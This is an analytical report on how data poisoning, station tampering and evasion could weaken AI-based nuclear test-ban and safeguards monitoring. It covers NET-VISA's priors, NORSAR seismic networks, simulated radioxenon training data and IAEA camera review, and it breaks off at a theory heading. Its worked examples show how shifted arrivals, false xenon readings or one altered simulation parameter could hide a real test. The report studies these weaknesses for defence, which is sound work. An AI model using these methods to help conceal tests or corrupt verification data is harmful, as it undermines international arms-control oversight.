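# Data Poisoning of AI-Based Nuclear Monitoring: Seismic, Radionuclide and Safeguards Systems

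## Nuclear monitoring and the meaning of data poisoning

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, whatever their size, place or purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, explains that disarmament treaties normally came out of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but negotiators there needed unanimity and failed to reach it in August 1996.

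The treaty has still not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that the 44 are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists five that have signed without ratifying (the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel), three that have done neither (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Persico's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026) reports that Tonga's accession in July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

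The organisation that is to run the treaty therefore exists only as a Preparatory Commission, based in Vienna and generally called the CTBTO (Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization). It already operates the treaty's monitoring system provisionally, and member states use the results. They cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so for now the international part of verification relies on remote sensors.

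### The monitoring network

When complete, the International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 stations as certified at the end of 2025, meaning that they meet the technical specifications and count as operational. Another eight had been built and were awaiting certification. At least one more station has been certified since then. Alaska Native News reports that an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October 2026.

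| Technology | Stations planned | Certified at end of 2025 | What it measures | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | 45 | Ground motion | Place, time and size of an event; signs of an explosion |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | 110 | Ground motion, on request | A more exact location |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Whether an explosion took place in the water |
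| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of the planned sites, xenon gas | Whether an explosion was nuclear |

Monitoring of underground tests, the only kind that any state has declared since the treaty opened for signature, relies mainly on seismic stations. Analysts locate an event from differences in arrival time between stations, and the shape of the waves helps them separate explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong P-waves (compression waves, the first to arrive) and weaker S-waves (shear waves). In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces weaker P-waves and stronger S-waves. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* illustrates the contrast with seismograms of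 North Korea's 2006 test and a 2002 earthquake in the same region. Analysts also compare the magnitude computed from waves that pass through the Earth with the magnitude computed from waves that travel along its surface; the first is relatively high for explosions. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can place a device.

None of this shows that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical charge makes the same kinds of wave. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* stresses that only radioactive debris settles that question. Rock usually traps the particles from an underground test, but noble gases, which hardly react with anything, may seep out through cracks. The one that matters for monitoring is radioxenon, the radioactive isotopes of xenon, but it is an imperfect indicator. Reactors and medical isotope plants also release it, sometimes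 in concentrations close to those of a weapon test, and a well-contained test may leave no detectable trace. According to CTBTO, radioxenon was detected after the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2013 but not after the one in 2009.

The network was designed to detect explosions down to about one kiloton of TNT equivalent. CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) puts the current detection threshold at around half a kiloton, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that, detection depends on whether a station is nearby, so it can depend on very few instruments.

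### From sensor to bulletin

At a seismic station, a seismometer turns ground motion into a voltage, a digitiser turns the voltage into numbers, and a computer packs the numbers for transmission. The station also attaches a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient check where the data came from and whether they have changed. The data then travel to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna over a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links.

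At the IDC, software first searches each station's record separately for signals that stand out from the noise. Network processing then groups signals from different stations that appear to belong to the same event. This is the harder step, because a typical day brings more than a hundred earthquakes and their waves arrive mixed together. The results are published in three automatic bulletins, called Standard Event Lists, which give the time, location and size of each event. They appear about one, four and six hours after recording. The first list triggers requests for data from auxiliary seismic stations, which are used to refine the second. The third includes data that arrived late.

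IDC analysts then review every event in the third list, discard those that are not real, separate events that the software has merged, and look for ones it missed. About half of the events pass this review and enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Event screening, the last automatic step, removes those whose waves, depth or other features mark them as natural.

CTBTO reports that in 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed that analysts should start from the bulletin produced by NET-VISA instead of the one from the older event-forming software. NET-VISA weighs possible events against expectations learned partly from past data. Analysts will still check its output and can add events it misses. But mistakes in the bulletin take up their time and attention, and a missing event is the easiest mistake to overlook.

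Radionuclide data follow a slower path. Each particulate station sends one gamma-ray spectrum a day, a plot in which every isotope shows up at its own energies. Software and then analysts sort the sample into one of five categories:

- Categories 1 and 2 cover natural radioactivity.
- Category 3 covers artificial isotopes that the station in question typically records, such as the remains of the Chernobyl accident at some European sites.
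- Categories 4 and 5 cover isotopes that matter for the treaty. A category 5 sample goes to two of the laboratories, whose analysis can take seven days.

Category 3 depends on the station's past records, which determine whether a finding counts as ordinary. This is true even where no machine learning is involved.

*Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (Chaari, 2025) explains that the states, not the IDC, judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Many states maintain a national data centre, an institute that receives the raw data and the bulletins and advises its government. Belgium's centre reviewed 463 particulate spectra in 2023 and found no clear indication of a nuclear explosion, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*; it also identified six xenon samples with an abnormal amount or mix of isotopes. This second review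 guards well against errors made in Vienna but less well against errors made at the station, because the national centres receive the false readings too.

The other large user of remote sensors in nuclear verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna. Its safeguards are checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Between inspectors' visits, the agency relies on cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors inside reactors, enrichment plants and fuel stores. Some of these instruments send data to its offices. The inspected state, or a company under its jurisdiction, runs the plants every day, but inspectors can examine the instruments and compare their readings with the operator's declared accounts of nuclear material.

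### Poisoning, tampering and evasion

A learned detector is software that finds or classifies events using parameters fitted to real or simulated data, called training data. A label is the answer recorded for a training example, such as "earthquake" or "explosion". Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to make the detector behave wrongly.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on such attacks and classifies the attacks by their effect. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's overall error rate. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning adds training examples that contain a chosen pattern, the trigger, and carry a label the attacker has chosen, so that the model later gives that label whenever the trigger is present. For a test-ban monitor, targeted and backdoor poisoning look more worrying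 than indiscriminate poisoning, because a detector that failed only for a certain valley or waveform could pass every routine check, while one that suddenly got ordinary earthquakes wrong would attract attention within days.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include interference with finished models and with reference works such as Wikipedia. The narrower meaning suits sensor networks better because the main worry there is that measurements and labels have been corrupted.

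Station tampering means altering what a station measures, stores or sends, whether or not a model later learns from it. It can do harm even in a system without machine learning, because a false seismogram can also fool a human analyst. Evasion means shaping an input so that an already trained model misjudges it, without changing the training data. Test-ban experts have long worried about a similar physical method called decoupling, in which a state sets off a device inside a large underground chamber to weaken the shock in the surrounding rock. The instruments still work correctly, but they record a misleadingly weak signal.

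A single act can be both tampering and poisoning. Here is an invented case. A radionuclide station measures xenon-133 every day, and over 99 days its readings average 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1. A simple detector raises an alarm at the average plus three standard deviations:

0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5

On the hundredth day, an attacker makes the station report 5.0 when the true value is 0.2. The alarm goes off, causing the first harm, a false positive, which is a report of something that did not happen. Analysts find no matching seismic event. The wind has been blowing from a medical isotope plant, so they attribute the reading to a civilian release and file it.

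Months later engineers refit the detector to all 100 days. The average has crept up to about 0.25, but the standard deviation has jumped to about 0.49, so the new alarm level is

0.25 + 3 × 0.49 ≈ 1.7

Now a real test sends xenon past the station at 1.2. The old detector would have flagged it, but the new one does not, even though nobody has broken into the archive or touched the software. A single false number caused the old detector to give a wrong result on the day it arrived, and then became part of the data that defines "normal" for the new detector.

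This example deliberately uses a fragile rule; one based on the median would hardly have moved. The two harms also do not always occur together. Suppose a host state shrinks the P-waves in the record of a small explosion until it resembles an earthquake, and analysts label it "earthquake". The tampering may hide the event, but training on the record would barely distort what a classifier learns about waveforms, because an earthquake-like wave carries the earthquake label. To poison a classifier, the attacker needs a mismatch between record and label, which means either tampering with the labels or, as with the xenon, producing a reading that honest analysts will explain away.

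### Who could alter the data, and why

The host state, the country where a station stands, has the easiest access to it. Hosts, or institutes they appoint, usually run the stations. They also pay to operate auxiliary seismic stations, including physical security. CTBTO notes that only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed an agreement or arrangement with the organisation on how it may work at their facilities. In Chernenko's interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and runs the stations on its territory itself. Other countries' stations limit what a host could gain from its access. More than 100 facilities recorded North Korea's test of September 2017, so no single host could have hidden it. A weak event that only one or two stations record would be easier to hide.

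An outside hacker starts with much less access. The network is closed, so an intruder would have to break into its links, a station computer or a data centre's archive. Because the CTBTO and station operators increasingly use the same network to control stations remotely, an intruder might reach settings as well as data.

Insiders work at a station, the IDC or a national data centre. Someone at a station can do roughly what a host can do, but on a smaller scale and with colleagues watching. An IDC analyst can alter the reviewed events, which no host controls, and so the labels that later detectors learn from.

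Suppliers also have access to the monitoring system, though they are easy to overlook. According to the CTBTO, the United States donated the software that the IDC is using as the baseline for its new seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound system. The Norwegian institute NORSAR contributed an interface for tracking how small an event the network could detect at a given time, and an archive of 20 years of historical data. Manufacturers send staff to service the xenon samplers at stations. Nothing suggests that any of these suppliers has abused this access, and a shared system could hardly work without such contributions. Their roles can also overlap with those of station operators and data centres. NORSAR's *Advancing CTBT and Monitoring Treaty Compliance* describes how the institute operates Norway's six monitoring stations, serves as the country's national data centre and supplies algorithms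 to the common system.

An attacker might want to hide a test, fake one, or discredit the monitoring system. The table cross-references these aims with the four kinds of access.

| Attacker | What it can reach | Hiding a test | Inventing a test | Discrediting the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Sensors, site and station computer on its own territory | Strongest motive when the test is its own; most promising for small events that few foreign stations record | Difficult, since stations in other countries would show nothing | Can send doubtful data and later cite the doubts in a dispute |
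| Outside hacker | Network links, remote controls, archives | Needs to alter several stations' data at once | Needs several stations' false data to agree with one another | Within reach: one proven break-in may be enough |
| Insider | One station, or the IDC's archive and labels | Can delete or relabel an event, although national centres keep the raw data | Can add an event, which colleagues will then examine | Can plant errors and leak them |
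| Supplier of data or software | Training data, models and code that many sites share | Can build in a blind spot for one region or one kind of signal | Can make a chosen signal set off an alarm | A flaw that comes to light casts doubt on years of bulletins |

Cinà and colleagues draw a related distinction between integrity violations, which let something escape detection while the system otherwise works normally, and availability violations, which disrupt normal operation. Hiding a test is an integrity violation. Discrediting the system is closer to an availability violation, but the attacker may need someone to find the false data, which would defeat an attempt to hide a test. Inventing a test is probably the hardest of the three, because a fake explosion needs consistent arrival times at many stations and, to pass for nuclear, may also need matching xenon readings days later.

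### How rare nuclear tests are

States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the half-century after 1945. Since the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 they have declared ten tests, if simultaneous detonations count as one:

- India: 11 and 13 May 1998
- Pakistan: 28 and 30 May 1998
- North Korea: 9 October 2006, 25 May 2009, 12 February 2013, 6 January 2016, 9 September 2016 and 3 September 2017

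The list may not be complete. In February 2026 a senior American official said that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test at its Lop Nor site in June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports the claim, China's denial, and the CTBTO's view that the available data, two very small events recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, are not enough to say with confidence whether a test took place.

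Nuclear tests are very rare among the events that monitoring stations detect. A conference poster by Qorbani counts about 760,000 events in 25 years of Reviewed Event Bulletins. Six of them were declared nuclear tests, or about one in 127,000. This base rate would still be tiny even if several secret tests had gone unrecognised.

Screening is expected to remove only 32% of reviewed events, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the IDC. Another 35% are expected to be set aside because they fall below magnitude 3.5, and 19% to lack enough data. The remaining 14% are examined but cannot be ruled out. In an average year of about 30,000 reviewed events, that last group comes to some 4,000, and in most years none of them is a declared nuclear test.

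All six confirmed cases also took place at Punggye-ri, a single test site in North Korea, so 25 years of reviewed bulletins contain no confirmed nuclear explosion from anywhere else. Training a learned detector to recognise a test in another country therefore requires examples from outside those bulletins, such as simulations or recordings of chemical blasts or pre-1996 tests.

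## What the systems in use learn from

Only models that learn from data can be poisoned, and nuclear monitoring relies on fewer of them than the current interest in AI might suggest. The main one at the IDC is NET-VISA, which has helped analysts find events since 2018. Norwegian seismologists have trained several neural networks on decades of recordings, but those are research models. The IAEA uses AI to sort surveillance footage and open-source information.

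### How NET-VISA builds an event

The older event-forming software at the IDC, Global Association, dates from the 1990s and has run since 2001 with only minor changes. It lays a grid over the Earth, tries out combinations of signals for each cell, and sorts out the overlaps using rules with many settings that engineers tune by hand. NET-VISA, which grew out of a March 2009 workshop on what machine learning could do for the IDC, instead learns most of its parameters from past bulletins.

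NET-VISA works from a list of detections rather than from the seismograms themselves. Station software extracts the detections from each record and gives each one a time, an amplitude, a direction and a slowness (a measure of how quickly the wave swept across the station, which helps to estimate how far it had come). NET-VISA then searches for the set of events that best explains the whole list. It classifies each detection as an arrival from an event, as coda (the reverberation that trails behind an earlier arrival) or as a false detection.

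The program first treats every detection as a possible P-wave and proposes an event that could have caused it. It then alternates between reassigning detections to events and adjusting the events. For each event, it tries 100 random variants within 2 degrees of latitude and longitude, 100 km in depth, 2 units of magnitude and 5 seconds in time, and keeps the best. At the end, it discards every event with a score below one.

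The score compares two explanations: either the event happened and caused these arrivals, or there was no event and they are all false detections or coda. On a logarithmic scale the contributions simply add up, as a toy version with only arrival times and location can show. Suppose that timing errors follow a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak and long tails, with a scale of 1 second. (For this curve the scale is the average size of the error.) An arrival that comes 1 second late then has a probability density of about 0.184 per second. Suppose also that a false detection turns up every two minutes on average, which gives a density of 1/120, or 0.0083 per second. The arrival adds

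ln(0.184 / 0.0083) ≈ 3.1

points to the event's score. Let the event lie somewhere unusual, so that its location costs 12.7 points. With four such arrivals the score is 4 × 3.1 − 12.7 = −0.3, and the program drops the event. With five it is 2.8, and the event stays.

Real arrivals usually count for more than this, because their direction, slowness and amplitude can also match. The real model also counts a missing detection against an event if the station should have recorded it.

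### Where the priors come from

A prior in a Bayesian model is a probability distribution set by a person or learned by the model before new data come in. NET-VISA has separate priors for each station and type of wave. These describe how far arrivals usually fall from the predicted time, direction and slowness, how strong the arrivals should be, and how often the station produces false detections.

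Most of the seismic priors come from the Late Event Bulletin, which contains every event that IDC analysts have saved, including those too weakly recorded for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In the IDC's early 2020 configuration, a program recomputed the priors for time, direction, slowness and amplitude every week from the latest 60 days of that bulletin. IDC staff had tried several window lengths and chosen the one with the lowest weighted error, which counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false alarm and did not account for resistance to tampering.

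The prior for location, by contrast, does not change from week to week. It is based on ten years of data from the International Seismological Centre, a body in England that merges reports from seismological agencies around the world. The developers also gave every point on Earth a small extra probability, since a state might test where no earthquake has ever occurred. The priors for infrasound and hydroacoustic stations were also static, at least in 2019. The infrasound priors came from one year of data, while the hydroacoustic priors came from whatever data the developers could find, because little archived data exists.

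NET-VISA has two main bodies of training data, with different owners. A host state that alters a seismic station can affect the priors for that station. It has much less influence on the location prior, which draws on an outside catalogue. National agencies do, however, contribute reports to that catalogue.

### Results and present role

From July 2018 to July 2019, the automatic bulletin from NET-VISA contained 86.36% of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, compared with 69.75% for the older software. Of the events each program listed, 52.54% of NET-VISA's and 55.90% of the older software's were not in the reviewed bulletin.

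This comparison is not quite neutral. NET-VISA learns from analysts' bulletins, so its output ought to resemble them. But the analysts worked through the older software's list first, which should have favoured the older software. A fairer test used events from 2013 that the International Seismological Centre had located to within 5 km. NET-VISA, the older software and the analysts all detected the same 93 of these events. NET-VISA alone detected another 93, and the analysts alone detected eight.

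That is a good result for NET-VISA, but it also shows that the bulletin it is trained on was missing dozens of real events in that sample, even though no one had tampered with it.

In a small test, two analysts re-examined three days of data that the IDC had already reviewed. NET-VISA proposed 116 additional events, and they accepted 42. Since the start of 2018, all analysts have used its suggestions after finishing the older software's list. Over the next 1,200 days, the Late Event Bulletin held 4.6% more events than in earlier periods of the same length, or about seven more a day.

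NET-VISA remained a supplement for years. In 2023, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues) still described tests of a full operational configuration. It also explains that the choice of software matters so much because the automatic event lists are the first IDC products that would point to a suspicious explosion.

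The member states' technical working group decided at its 65th session to make NET-VISA the analysts' starting point. NORSAR (2025) places that session shortly before a scientific conference that opened in Vienna on 8 September 2025. According to CTBTO, the group approved a version "configured with long term priors" and agreed that authorised users should also receive that version's bulletin. CTBTO's annual report, published in June 2026, records the approval but gives no date for the changeover.

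The long-term priors considerably change how NET-VISA learns and what an attacker would have to do to poison it. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes priors built from roughly five to ten years of data and then used for a year or more. The stated aim is consistency. A model that changes every week may treat the same signals differently in March and in May, which makes it harder for governments to compare the bulletin across years.

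### How altered arrivals could enter the priors

An altered arrival has to get through several steps before NET-VISA can learn from it. Station software must detect it, and event-forming software must attach it to an event. An analyst then reviews the event and can correct the arrival time, remove the arrival or reject the event. Only what the analyst saves goes into the Late Event Bulletin.

This review is a real obstacle. If a dozen stations agree to within a second or two and one is ten seconds off, the analyst will probably remove the outlier, which keeps it from distorting the timing prior. But the bulletin then shows a station that apparently failed to record the event. If this happens often enough, a model that learns detection rates from the bulletin may underestimate how often that station detects events. As with the xenon reading that honest analysts explained away, a sensible correction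 can itself affect what a model learns.

Suppose nevertheless that the false arrivals get through. A station's timing errors average 1 second, and someone shifts 10% of its arrivals by 10 seconds. The best-fitting Laplace scale is the average distance from the median, which hardly moves, so the new scale is about

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 seconds.

Increasing the station's scale from 1 second to 1.9 seconds only slightly changes the toy score for a genuine arrival 1 second late, from about 3.1 points to about 2.9. It has a larger effect on which arrivals count in favour of an event, raising the limit from about 4.1 seconds off to about 6.6. The program may therefore attach unrelated signals to an event, put it in the wrong place or build one that never happened.

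An attacker might use smaller shifts to avoid the analysts' notice, but these have less effect. Shifting 10% of the arrivals by 2 seconds raises the scale only to about 1.1.

A steady offset looks more promising for the attacker. If every arrival at the station is 2 seconds late throughout the window, the learned distribution keeps the same scale but its centre moves by 2 seconds. When the attacker stops, unaltered arrivals look 2 seconds early, and each loses about 1.1 points on average. Analysts might attribute the delay to geology, because waves do reach some stations consistently early or late, and the IDC corrects for this. A sudden start would give the attack away, because the rock under a station cannot easily explain it.

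The length of the training window now matters. The table compares six days of tampering under the old and new arrangements. The comparison assumes that the attacker shifts every arrival on those days by 10 seconds, the number of arrivals per day is constant, and no analyst intervenes.

| | 60-day window, weekly refit | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals altered | 10% | 0.16% |
| Fitted scale (honest value: 1 second) | 1.9 seconds | About 1.015 seconds |
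| Tampering needed to alter 10% | 6 days | About a year |
| How long the false data matter | About two months | At least as long as the priors stay in use; up to ten years if each refit reuses the old data |

The longer window makes a brief attack at a station less useful. It would be hard to keep up ten-second errors for a year undetected at a station whose data dozens of national centres can examine. But false data that get in stay much longer, and they cause no sudden change in the model's behaviour that would reveal the damage.

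The longer window also shifts some of the risk from station operators to insiders. Someone with access to the IDC's archive, which now covers about 30 years, could edit old arrivals in bulk instead of waiting a year. States have copies of the bulletins, so the edits would be revealed if someone compared them with the archive before the refit.

Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, its mistakes also affect the next set of training data, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a distorted prior makes the program miss weak events in some region. Analysts can add such events, but under the procedure of early 2020 they did not search systematically for missed events. They added one by hand when they happened to notice a strong signal that did not belong to any event on the list. An event that nobody adds never enters the Late Event Bulletin, so it is missing from the data used for the next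 refit. Long-term priors slow this loop because they rarely change.

### Which explosions a distorted prior could hide

During testing, someone asked whether NET-VISA might overlook an explosion in a place without earthquakes, since its location prior would count against it. The developers' published reply, which answers part of this worry, uses North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013. In a rerun of that year's data, the test had an event score of 821.5 and a location score of −12.7. Location scores for all events in the rerun ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. With the lowest of these location scores, the test would have lost another 11.1 points and still scored about 810.

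So no plausible change to the location prior would have hidden that explosion. It is less clear from these figures whether changes to the priors for individual stations could have, since those priors affect the much larger part of the score that comes from the arrivals.

But the harm from one bad station is limited. If an arrival no longer fits, the program can treat it as false. The event then loses that arrival's contribution and incurs a penalty because the station appears to have detected nothing. A well-recorded event can withstand this. Even for North Korea's first test in 2006, a small explosion of magnitude 4.1, the older software built the event from 13 arrivals.

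Small events have no such reserve. In the toy example, the event survived with five arrivals and disappeared with four, so spoiling one station was enough. The Reviewed Event Bulletin has a similar threshold because an event needs at least three primary stations to qualify. If it has exactly three and one drops out, it stays in the Late Event Bulletin at best. This would happen with or without machine learning, so the vulnerability of small events is not entirely due to NET-VISA.

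The automatic event list for a whole region can depend heavily on a few auxiliary stations, as a case from the eastern Mediterranean illustrates. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events in a rectangle around the Aegean, while the older software listed 1,478. Worldwide, NET-VISA's list was only 16% longer. The developers think the regional difference is most likely due to NET-VISA making more use of auxiliary stations there. The one it used most is on Crete. NET-VISA attached 5,050 of that station's detections to events in the area, compared with 331 for the older software. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events, so this was probably an improvement. But the host of the most heavily used station would also have more influence over the bulletin than you would expect from one station among 321.

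### Neural networks trained on seismic arrays

NET-VISA uses the detections it is given. Seismologists at NORSAR are trying to improve the step before it, in which software picks signals out of the noise. Their model takes the seismogram itself as input, and its training labels are the arrival times that analysts have marked.

*Deep learning models for regional phase detection on seismic stations* (Myklebust and Köhler, 2024) adapts PhaseNet, a widely used neural network that marks P- and S-wave arrivals. It adds transformer blocks, which help the network relate distant parts of a long recording. This helps at regional distances, where the S-wave can arrive minutes after the P-wave. Using a single station of ARCES, an array in the far north of Norway, the adapted model did better than the existing detector for the whole array. The result is promising, but the test on continuous data covered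 only four days, too short a period to show much about how the model treats very rare signals.

A related NORSAR model classifies waves and estimates the direction they came from. It learned from the arrivals of more than 30,000 events in three decades of reviewed Scandinavian bulletins, and identified the wave type correctly in up to 99% of cases.

The newest work, by Köhler and colleagues, appeared in 2026 in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Machine Learning and Computation*. An array is a group of seismometers a short distance apart, and the question was how best to combine them. As Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports, the researchers took 30 years of readings from arrays run by NORSAR and others and tried three approaches:

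- Running the model on each sensor separately and combining the results was the least accurate.
- Combining the sensors' signals by a classic method first, and then training the model on the sum, was the most accurate.
- Giving the model every sensor's data at once, and letting training settle how to combine them, came between the two in accuracy and needed the least computing. The researchers recommend it for real-time monitoring.

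These designs would probably react differently to a single altered sensor, although the study was not about tampering. In a plain sum of 25 sensors, each contributes a twenty-fifth unless its signal is abnormally large, which is easy to spot. If the weights are learned in training instead, the model might rely on a few good sensors, and an attacker would want to know which ones. These differences matter little against a host state, which controls the entire array.

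The model also recognised S-waves poorly outside the regions it had trained on, though it still recognised P-waves well. Eos mentions training on global data as a remedy. This would improve the detector, but it would also bring in recordings from many more operators and labels from many more analysts. More people could then corrupt the training set, though each would contribute a smaller share of it.

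All of this is research so far. In *Assessing deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines*, Kohler, Dando and colleagues (2025) say deep learning could complement or perhaps replace traditional methods for finding arrivals, classifying them, and telling earthquakes from mining events. They saw clear improvements for events in northern Europe.

The last of those steps is the most sensitive to false labels. An arrival time that is off by a second is a small error, but classifying an explosion as an earthquake could hide a nuclear test. A model trained only on earthquakes and mining events has no class for a nuclear test and would most likely classify one as a mining blast, so an analyst who skips everything in that class could miss it.

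Labels can be wrong even when no one has tampered with them. *Exploring Deep Learning Approaches for Seismic Detection and Discrimination in Norway* (Neves, Ottemöller and Rondenay, 2026) found events that the existing catalogue had misclassified. It used a self-supervised method, in which a network first learns patterns from unlabelled recordings. The method separated blasts from earthquakes with an F1-score of 0.93, or up to 0.94 with an additional layer trained on labels. (The F1-score combines the share of a model's blast calls that are right with the share of real blasts it finds; 1 is perfect.)

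This is encouraging for anyone looking for false labels, because the method does not assume that the labels are correct. But a deliberately wrong label would be mixed in with accidental ones, so finding it would not prove that anyone had tampered with the data. Neves and colleagues plan to retrain detection models on data that their method has sorted. One model's output would then become another's training data, and an error in the first could spread without any analyst having made it.

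Some of these materials are public. *Phase picker models and training data* (Köhler and Myklebust, 2024) contains NORSAR's trained models and part of the recordings and labels. An attacker can study the models, which mainly helps with evasion. For poisoning, publication probably helps defenders more, because anyone can compare a suspect archive with the public copy. The CTBTO is more restrictive with its own data but shares some for research. At the end of 2025, it had 28 active contracts giving 60 users in 13 countries free access to selected recordings. If nobody in Vienna catches a false reading, it can reach these researchers' models too.

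### Radioxenon and simulated explosions

The IDC's radionuclide software still appears mostly conventional. CTBTO mentions machine learning when describing its seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound processing, but for xenon software it describes updated analysis algorithms. These algorithms process data from beta–gamma detectors, which look for an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray emitted at almost the same time. Few background events produce such pairs, so even a handful of xenon atoms can be detectable.

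In 2025 the IDC was working towards a single algorithm for all detectors of this type. It also gives national data centres the same program for examining spectra that its own analysts use. This saves effort and makes results comparable, but a fault in the shared code, accidental or deliberate, would affect the IDC and many of the national centres that are supposed to check its work.

For xenon, as for particulates, analysts rely on past data to judge what is normal at a given place. By the end of 2025, 32 of the 40 planned xenon systems were installed and 26 were certified. To understand the background better, the CTBTO also runs three mobile systems in Japan, at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka. The project is meant to supply data for checking the monitoring system and developing better ways to recognise suspicious releases. An attacker may prefer to target a few instruments that help define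 what is normal rather than one that only reports the current value.

The network has detected radioxenon after only a couple of declared tests, and two or three samples are too few to train a model to recognise xenon from a nuclear test. Developers usually simulate examples instead. They calculate which isotopes an explosion would produce, model their decay, add realistic background and detector noise, and label the result "explosion".

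This creates an entry point that has nothing to do with stations. Whoever writes the simulation, or sets its parameters, decides what an explosion looks like to the model. Consider two isotopes, xenon-135, with a half-life of 9.14 hours, and xenon-133, with one of about 126 hours. A high ratio of the first to the second is one sign of a recent explosion. Each day of waiting reduces this ratio, because xenon-135 decays so much faster. Leaving aside the new xenon that forms from decaying iodine, it falls by a factor of

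2^(24/9.14) / 2^(24/126) ≈ 5.4

every 24 hours. Now imagine that somebody changes one number in the simulation, so that every simulated gas sample is a day younger than it should be. All the "explosion" examples then have ratios more than five times too high. A model trained on them may well dismiss a real test as a reactor release, because its ratio looks too low.

Altering the simulated examples would leave the station data correct and every digital signature valid, since signatures protect measurements and no station ever measured these examples. The change need not look like sabotage, because how long gas takes to seep out of the rock is uncertain and experts could defend a range of values. But a simulation is much easier to repeat than a measurement. A second team with its own code could notice the discrepancy in an afternoon, and the few real samples from past tests, though useless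 for training, could still serve as a check. The danger is greatest when many groups download the same simulated data set and none makes its own.

Real past events can also serve as templates, without training a model. The IDC is preparing software that compares a new event's waveforms with those of earlier events, as part of a service that states will be able to request under the treaty. If the waveforms match closely, the events probably had similar sources in nearly the same place. An altered or missing template could prevent such a match. The templates come from the same archive, but altering or removing them is not data poisoning in the strict sense, because no model learns from them.

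### AI in the IAEA's safeguards

The IAEA already uses AI in a supporting role. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarises a workshop that the agency's safeguards department held with 30 outside experts in January 2025. It mentions two uses that were already saving time: finding and ranking relevant open-source information, and reviewing surveillance footage. It also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors, "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This is one of the workshop's findings, which were to feed into internal policies, so it describes the agency's position more than a binding rule.

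The restriction protects against the worst case, in which a corrupted model clears a state by itself. It protects less against a model that selects what people look at. Cameras at a fuel store record far more images than anyone can study, and automated review is meant to let inspectors skip most of them. If a poisoned model ranks a fuel transfer as routine, the inspector still draws the conclusion, but without having seen the transfer.

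The agency's training data are also more open to manipulation than the test-ban network's, because the inspected party arranges what happens in front of the cameras in a safeguarded plant. It could move a crane or a flask in an unusual but innocent way, week after week, with a good explanation each time. If the agency later trains a model on that footage, the model will learn to treat the movement as normal, even though nobody has tampered with a camera or a file. Inspectors can still go to the plant and count the fuel, whereas the CTBTO cannot yet send anyone to a suspected test site.

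The IAEA discusses bad training data mainly as a quality problem, in which errors, prejudices and distortions make a model's results unfair or misleading. The workshop addressed deliberate manipulation in connection with AI agents, calling for strong safeguards against unauthorised access and altered data. Several of its suggestions would nevertheless affect the risk of poisoning. It suggested using large ready-made models that can detect unexpected movements after seeing few or no labelled examples, which would give the inspected state less influence over the training and the model's supplier more. It also suggested supplementing scarce real images with synthetic ones, while testing how well the resulting models work in practice. Finally, it advised using small, simple models where they are good enough, partly because it is easier to see how they reach their results.

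## Theory: how little false data is needed when real events are rare

A large data set usually protects a model from a few bad examples, because the good ones far outnumber them. IDC analysts saved 42,782 events in 2013, but only one was a declared nuclear test. A wrong label on something that looks like an explosion may therefore be offset by a single correct label or none, rather than by the thousands available for ordinary earthquakes.

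Learning theorists have worked out how much damage an attacker in this position can do. Their results show limits on what can be guaranteed for any detector from its training data alone. Because the results concern idealised learners, they cannot predict how a particular detector will behave.

### Kearns and Li's limit

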